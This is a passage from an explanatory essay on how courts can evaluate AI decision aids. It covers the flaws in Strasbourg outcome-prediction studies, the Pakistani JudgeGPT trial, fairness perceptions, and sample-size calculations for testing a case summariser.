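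Simulations in which the algorithm decides alone don't show what a judge would do with its advice. In a 2019 laboratory experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who received a risk score predicted better than people who didn't, but still considerably worse than the score alone, so there was no complementarity.

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the three questions to the phases of a drug trial, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take up the comparison. It is useful as a warning against stopping early, but it doesn't fit tools that do worse than the judge. A drug that does worse than the existing treatment is usually not tested further, but such a tool may still be worth testing with her, as the example of the 70% tool shows. A program that lists possibly overlooked documents could be wrong about most of them and still find the lease.

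### Predicting Strasbourg judgments

Research on the Strasbourg Court shows how much can go wrong in assessing how good a tool is. In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that a program could predict with 79% accuracy whether the Court would find a violation. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports that the study used 584 cases, half of them violations, and that later researchers criticised the small sample and found lower accuracy when they applied similar methods to more cases.

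The even split matters because the Court usually finds a violation when a case reaches judgment. In *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions*, O'Sullivan and Beel (2019) therefore trained models for 12 articles of the Convention on balanced data but tested them on sets with the same share of violations as in the past. The models were right 68.83% of the time. A rule that always chose the more common outcome for the article in question was right 86.68% of the time.

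The models had probably learnt something, since always answering "violation" would score only 50% on a balanced set. But for most articles the simple rule can never identify a case without a violation, so its 86.68% accuracy has no practical value to the Court either. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that is often wrong from a rule that gives no information about the case. Reporting both missed violations and wrongly predicted ones is more informative. On average, O'Sullivan and Beel's models recognised only about 69% of the violations. The test was realistic only for judgments, not for incoming applications, most of which fail.

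A deeper problem is that many studies that claim to predict outcomes instead sort finished judgments by their outcome, a distinction Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022) draw in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*. These studies remove the Court's legal reasoning and verdict, then give the model the section on the facts. But that section is part of the final judgment, and its writers generally knew the result when they finished it.

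The facts in a judgment can hint at the outcome without anyone cheating. As *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) explains, the Court may stress the national authorities' failures when it finds a violation and their efforts to comply when it doesn't. It may also select facts to show that a case resembles a precedent or differs from it. A model that relies on this emphasis can score well on old judgments but badly on new applications, which applicants or their lawyers write before anyone knows the result. The factor model had a similar advantage in its tests, because the researchers took its inputs from the Court's own findings.

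The mistake is widespread. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) surveyed more than 150 papers in the field and concluded that only about 7% actually predict court decisions.

Reported scores have not risen steadily with newer models. *The Judge Variable* gives a score of up to 82% for neural networks trained on about 11,000 Strasbourg cases in 2019, and describes the results of later, more advanced models on 20,000 cases as more modest. The language models that Engel and colleagues tested averaged up to 96%, though on only 13 cases. These scores come from different data, so they don't establish a trend.

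Suppose a future model correctly forecasts 90% of outcomes from the application form alone. The Court would still have to find out whether a Registry lawyer does as well with the same form. Even if the model did better, it is unclear what a judge should do with a prediction that a violation is 90% likely. *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) argues that a prediction can help in an individual case only if it comes with a legal justification, and that only the justification should then matter to the judge. That seems right for the decision itself, but a prediction without a justification could still help the Registry choose files for a second look, for instance when a lawyer proposes to reject an application that the model predicts will succeed.

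### The trial in Pakistan

The largest experiment on giving judges a language model took place in Pakistan's trial courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the Pakistani judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It retrieves passages from about 128,000 judgments and 943 statutes, and its answers have footnotes that the judge can open.

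The 1,559 judges who took part, about half of the country's trial judges, had all volunteered. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One got the tool and a course on using it, with six evening lectures, practical exercises and repeated warnings to check the output. Another got the tool and a general course on technology and law. The control group got only the general course.

| | Tool and course on the tool | Tool and general course | General course only |
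|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Start | March 2024, September 2024 or February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Extra logins per judge, compared with the control group | 56 | 10 | – |
| Extra prompts per judge, compared with the control group | 212 | 25 | – |

Training clearly affected how much judges used the tool. Judges who took the specific course used it more than those who took the general course. Their earlier start does not fully explain the gap, which was also large when Mehmood and colleagues compared judges the same number of weeks after they got access. By week 40, judges with the specific course had sent more than 200 prompts each, and judges with the general course had sent fewer than 50.

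In the follow-up survey, however, 55% of the control group said they used some generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week. The figure was about 13 percentage points higher among judges with the tool and its course. When the researchers counted only those who had started in February 2025, at the same time as the control group, the difference shrank to about 8 points and could have been due to chance. The trial therefore compares judges who had a specialised, supervised tool with a control group in which many used a public chatbot.

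### What judges asked for

In the chat logs, judges asked general legal questions in about 40% of their conversations on average, asked for improvements to a text in 17%, for new text in 15% and for statutes or precedents in 12%. In about 8%, they asked how to decide a particular case. One judge asked "what should be the fate of case?" after describing a dispute between two brothers over a family business.

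Mehmood and colleagues also sorted the conversations by the role the judge gave the tool. In more than half, the judge only sought information. In nearly a fifth, the judge had already decided and wanted the result written up or edited. In another 18%, the judge left a substantial part of the work to the tool, such as deciding the outcome or giving reasons, with little guidance beyond the facts. They conclude that judges did not treat JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That conclusion fits most of the conversations, but 18% is a large share if those are the ones that shape judgments. The logs don't show how often the judge adopted the answer.

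Judges who took the specific course used the tool more to improve and summarise texts, and less for open legal questions, which the course had described as prone to invented answers. This is good evidence that training can change habits. It is less certain that all of the change was for the better, since the course presented summarising as a valuable, low-risk use, but Ms Lenart lost her case because of a summary.

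### More resolved cases

The headline result is that courts with more trained users resolved more cases. Pakistan publishes figures by district, not by judge, so the researchers calculated what share of each district's judges had received the tool and its course in March 2024. They then compared how the number of resolved cases changed in 2024 across 118 districts. In their main estimate, a rise in that share from 0 to 1 goes with 9,239 more resolved cases a year. The median district had a share of about 0.2:

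0.2 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the average of 29,201

This estimate compares districts with many early users to districts with few, rather than the three groups in the table. The official figures end in December 2024, two months before the control group and the group with the general course began. Which volunteers started in March was random, but the number of judges who volunteered in each district was not, and a district's share of early users depends on both. Mehmood and colleagues answer that districts with high and low shares looked alike beforehand and had followed similar trends. That helps, but a district where many judges sign up for a course on AI may also have a new chief judge who is clearing the backlog.

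The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If a fifth of the judges account for a 6.3% rise in a district's output, they must have resolved about 32% more cases each on average (6.3 ÷ 0.2), unless colleagues without the tool also worked faster. The survey data showed no sign that those colleagues benefited. A 32% increase is large for a chatbot to which judges sent about five prompts a week, particularly as they did not report working longer hours.

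The published summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of treated judges, although a share can't exceed 1. This may be a labelling error, but it needs clearing up because the estimate rests on this variable. An alternative calculation based on the logarithm of the number of treated judges also finds an increase, but it is only weakly significant with all controls included. The tool and its course therefore probably helped courts to resolve more cases, but the figure of 6.3% is much less certain than its small published margin of error suggests. The estimated saving of 38.50 dollars for every dollar spent depends on the same figure.

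District totals also don't show whether the additional cases were easy ones that judges took first while difficult ones waited. They count a case as resolved whether the judge heard all the witnesses or dismissed it on a technicality.

### Appeals and the quality of judgments

A court that works faster may make more mistakes. Mehmood and colleagues checked for this by measuring appeals within the trial courts, which normally number about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. The rate fell by less than 1% in districts with more early users. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the fall is no longer statistically significant under the strictest correction for testing several outcomes. The more useful finding is that appeals did not visibly rise.

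Even this says little about errors. Imagine that the judges with the tool went from 10 wrong decisions in 100 to 12, and that one in twenty of the additional losers appealed. In a district where a fifth of the judges had the tool, appeals would rise by 0.2 per 1,000 cases:

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.2

That is about 1% of the usual number, when those judges make a fifth more errors. Appeals also depend on whether people can afford a lawyer and whether the judgment persuades them. If a language model makes a wrong judgment read better, the losing party may be less likely to appeal. Ms Lenart appealed, but the appeal court would not hear her. It will take years to find out whether higher courts overturn the Pakistani judgments.

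The researchers also examined judgments that participants had submitted during the courses. A language model compared each judge's earlier and later judgments without being told which was which. It rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for judges given the tool and its course, against 42% in the control group. The comparison covers only 259 judges, and a joint test of the two groups with the tool could not rule out chance. Length, readability and the number of legal arguments did not change noticeably, nor did the researchers' measures of biased language about women or religion.

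To check the model's ratings, two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the pairs. The model's ratings matched theirs 71% of the time, almost as often as the lawyers' ratings matched each other (73%). This is a sensible check, but the lawyers and the model assessed only the text, and no one compared the judgments with the case files. A clear, well-structured judgment can still overlook evidence such as a lease. No other part of the trial tests whether a judge reached the right result, so the trial can't show complementarity. It does support training judges on the particular tool they will use, and it suggests that courts may become faster without an obvious rise in complaints.

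### Perceived fairness

When correctness is hard to measure, researchers can ask people whether a procedure seems fair. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, did this in two experiments with 7,651 participants, describing sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

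People generally regard a decision by a machine as less fair than one by a human judge. When a human judge decided with a machine's recommendation, this gap disappeared among white and conservative participants and narrowed among Black liberals, even if the judge barely examined the recommendation.

The result confirms that people value a human decision-maker, which matters because courts depend on losing parties accepting their decisions. But participants gave a quick signature about the same credit as a careful review, so a court can't learn from their answers which of the two it has. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a bad algorithmic process look legitimate. A court that evaluated its tools with satisfaction surveys could raise its scores by advertising the judge's role, even while giving her less time to review cases.

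Participants also knew only what the researchers told them. Before the newspaper article appeared, Ms Lenart might have called her hearing unfair because she lost, or fair because a judge listened to her, but neither answer would have revealed the missing lease.

### What can stand in for a right answer

Some legal questions have checkable answers, such as whether a deadline has passed or whether a cited judgment exists. Where Ms Lenart's brother slept is also a question of fact, even if the evidence is incomplete. But two good judges could disagree about whether the city should have reclaimed the full 4,340 euros. An evaluation should assess questions like this separately, or disagreement about them will hide errors on the others.

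For contested questions, a blind panel of experts is probably the best substitute. Three experienced judges or lawyers read the complete file separately, without seeing the original decision or any output from the tool, and the majority view counts as correct. If each of them is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

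The three panel members' mistakes won't be fully independent, because they learnt the same doctrine and read the same incomplete file. The Pakistani lawyers disagreed in about a quarter of the pairs where both had a preference. If a panel splits that often on outcomes, the court should publish the rate of disagreement and perhaps count a decision as an error only if all three members reject it.

Agreement between judges is easier to measure. The court gives two judges the same files and counts how often they reach the same result. Consistency has some value of its own. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi illustrate this with studies of asylum cases, which found extreme differences between judges even though cases were assigned at random. But a tool can produce agreement by leading everyone to the same mistake. Two judges who read a summary that omits the lease will probably agree that the brother lived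 with Ms Lenart. Higher agreement is an improvement only if a panel also finds fewer errors.

A reversal on appeal has more legal authority than any panel's assessment, because the higher court's view is binding. But reversals share the weaknesses of appeal rates and have others. The higher court may defer to the first judge on the facts and so leave a wrong finding in place. It may also reverse because the law has changed, which is not the fault of the judge or the tool. Reversals are best used as a warning. If five judgments are reversed because documents were missing from a summary, the court should stop using the summariser without waiting for a statistical analysis.

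Averages can also hide errors that fall on one group. A court has to choose what equal treatment means, because the common measures of it conflict when the predicted outcome occurs more often in one group than in another. Suppose Ms Lenart's city has two groups of 1,000 claimants each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an overpayment | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 160 | 80 |
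| Flagged wrongly | 40 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of overpayments found | 80% | 80% |
| Share of correct claims flagged | 5.0% | 2.2% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model finds the same share of overpayments in each. Yet an honest claimant in group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. The city could equalise that risk, but then one of the other two rates would have to differ unless the model were perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most studies of risk tools check only whether a high score is equally reliable across groups, but an honest claimant's risk of investigation (the last row) matters more to someone like Ms Lenart, who has done nothing wrong.

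### An evaluation plan for an administrative court

Suppose an administrative court with 1,000 benefit cases a year wants to know whether its summariser helps. It plans to require the judge to read both sides' arguments and consult an index before she opens the summary.

1. **Decide what counts as an error.** The court might count any case in which a blind panel would decide differently, and separately any case in which the judge overlooked a document that could have changed the result. It publishes these definitions, and the version of the tool, before it starts. If the supplier changes the model halfway through, the results no longer describe one tool.

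2. **Test the tool alone on closed files.** Lawyers mark the decisive documents in 300 old files, and the court checks whether the summaries mention them. If not one is missing, the true rate of summaries with such an omission is probably below 1% (a rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of files). If ten are missing, the court can save itself the rest of the plan.

3. **Compare it with people.** Court assistants summarise the same files by hand, and judges without a summary list the documents they consider decisive. A summariser doesn't decide who wins, so this is where the court can look for complementarity. Judge and summary together should find more decisive documents than either finds alone.

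4. **Randomise live cases.** Chance decides whether the judge gets the summary. The court also creates summaries for the other cases but keeps them locked away until the judgment is final, so that it can later see what they would have contained. Judges remain free to ignore the summary. The analysis counts each case in the group to which chance assigned it, because judges may skip the tool in the hardest cases.

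5. **Have the panel review the decisions.** It receives the files without any sign of which group they belong to. The court also records time spent, cost, and errors by group and by type of case.

A party would have a strong objection to a lottery influencing how a judge prepares a case if the court already knew which method was better. Until it knows, using the tool in every case is also an experiment, but nobody learns from it because there is no comparison. The court should still tell the parties about the lottery, let them correct the summary, and stop the experiment if serious errors appear. For decisions that can't be undone, such as a deportation, testing the tool on closed files would be safer.

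How many cases does the court need? For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of cases in each group, p₁ is the error rate without the tool, and p₂ is the rate with it. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If the tool reduces errors from 10% to 8%:

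n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

| Fall in the error rate | Cases per group | Time for a court with 1,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 5% | about 430 | 10 months |
| From 10% to 8% | about 3,200 | more than 6 years |
| From 10% to 9% | about 13,500 | 27 years |

A small court can therefore detect only large effects by itself. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 8% would spare 20 people a year a wrong decision, but the court could not prove the improvement before the software became obsolete. Changes in error rates by group are even harder to detect, because each comparison uses only part of the cases.

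The panel's own mistakes increase the number of cases needed. If it wrongly classifies 6% of decisions, true error rates of 10% and 8% will look like 14.8% and 13.0%. Because the measured difference is smaller and the random variation greater, the court would need about 6,100 cases per group. Even the original 6,400 cases would take three reviewers a total of 38,400 hours, if each spent two hours per file.

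A court testing a tool should randomise cases rather than judges, even though randomising judges takes less effort. Decisions by the same judge resemble each other, so 100 of them contain less information than 100 decisions by different judges. If judges are randomised, the required number of cases is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per judge and r measures how similar the errors are across one judge's cases. With 100 cases per judge and an r of only 0.02, the court would need about three times as many cases. Randomising cases avoids most of this increase, although judges who decide some cases with the tool and others without it may carry habits from one group to the other.

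Using closed files makes it possible to test the tool on fewer files. One judge decides a file with the summary and another decides the same file without it. Hard files are hard for both judges, so comparing their decisions on the same file removes much of the noise. Suppose 6% of the files go wrong either way, 4% go wrong only without the tool and 2% only with it. The error rates are again 10% and 8%, but about 1,170 files would be enough, each decided twice. This design is less realistic, because the judges know that nobody's rent depends on the result and they can't question Ms Lenart.

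Pooling cases across courts solves more of the problem. Together, seven courts of this size could complete the trial of 6,400 live cases in a year if they used the same version of the tool and defined errors the same way. A justice ministry or judicial council would have to organise this, preferably with independent researchers handling the data.

Many courts will buy a summariser mainly to save time and will be content if errors don't increase, but that is no easier to prove. To rule out a rise of two percentage points with similar confidence, a court would need about 3,500 cases per group. With 500 per group and an error rate of 10% in both, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.7 points either way. The court could truthfully report that it found no difference, although the tool might have raised the error rate to almost 14%.
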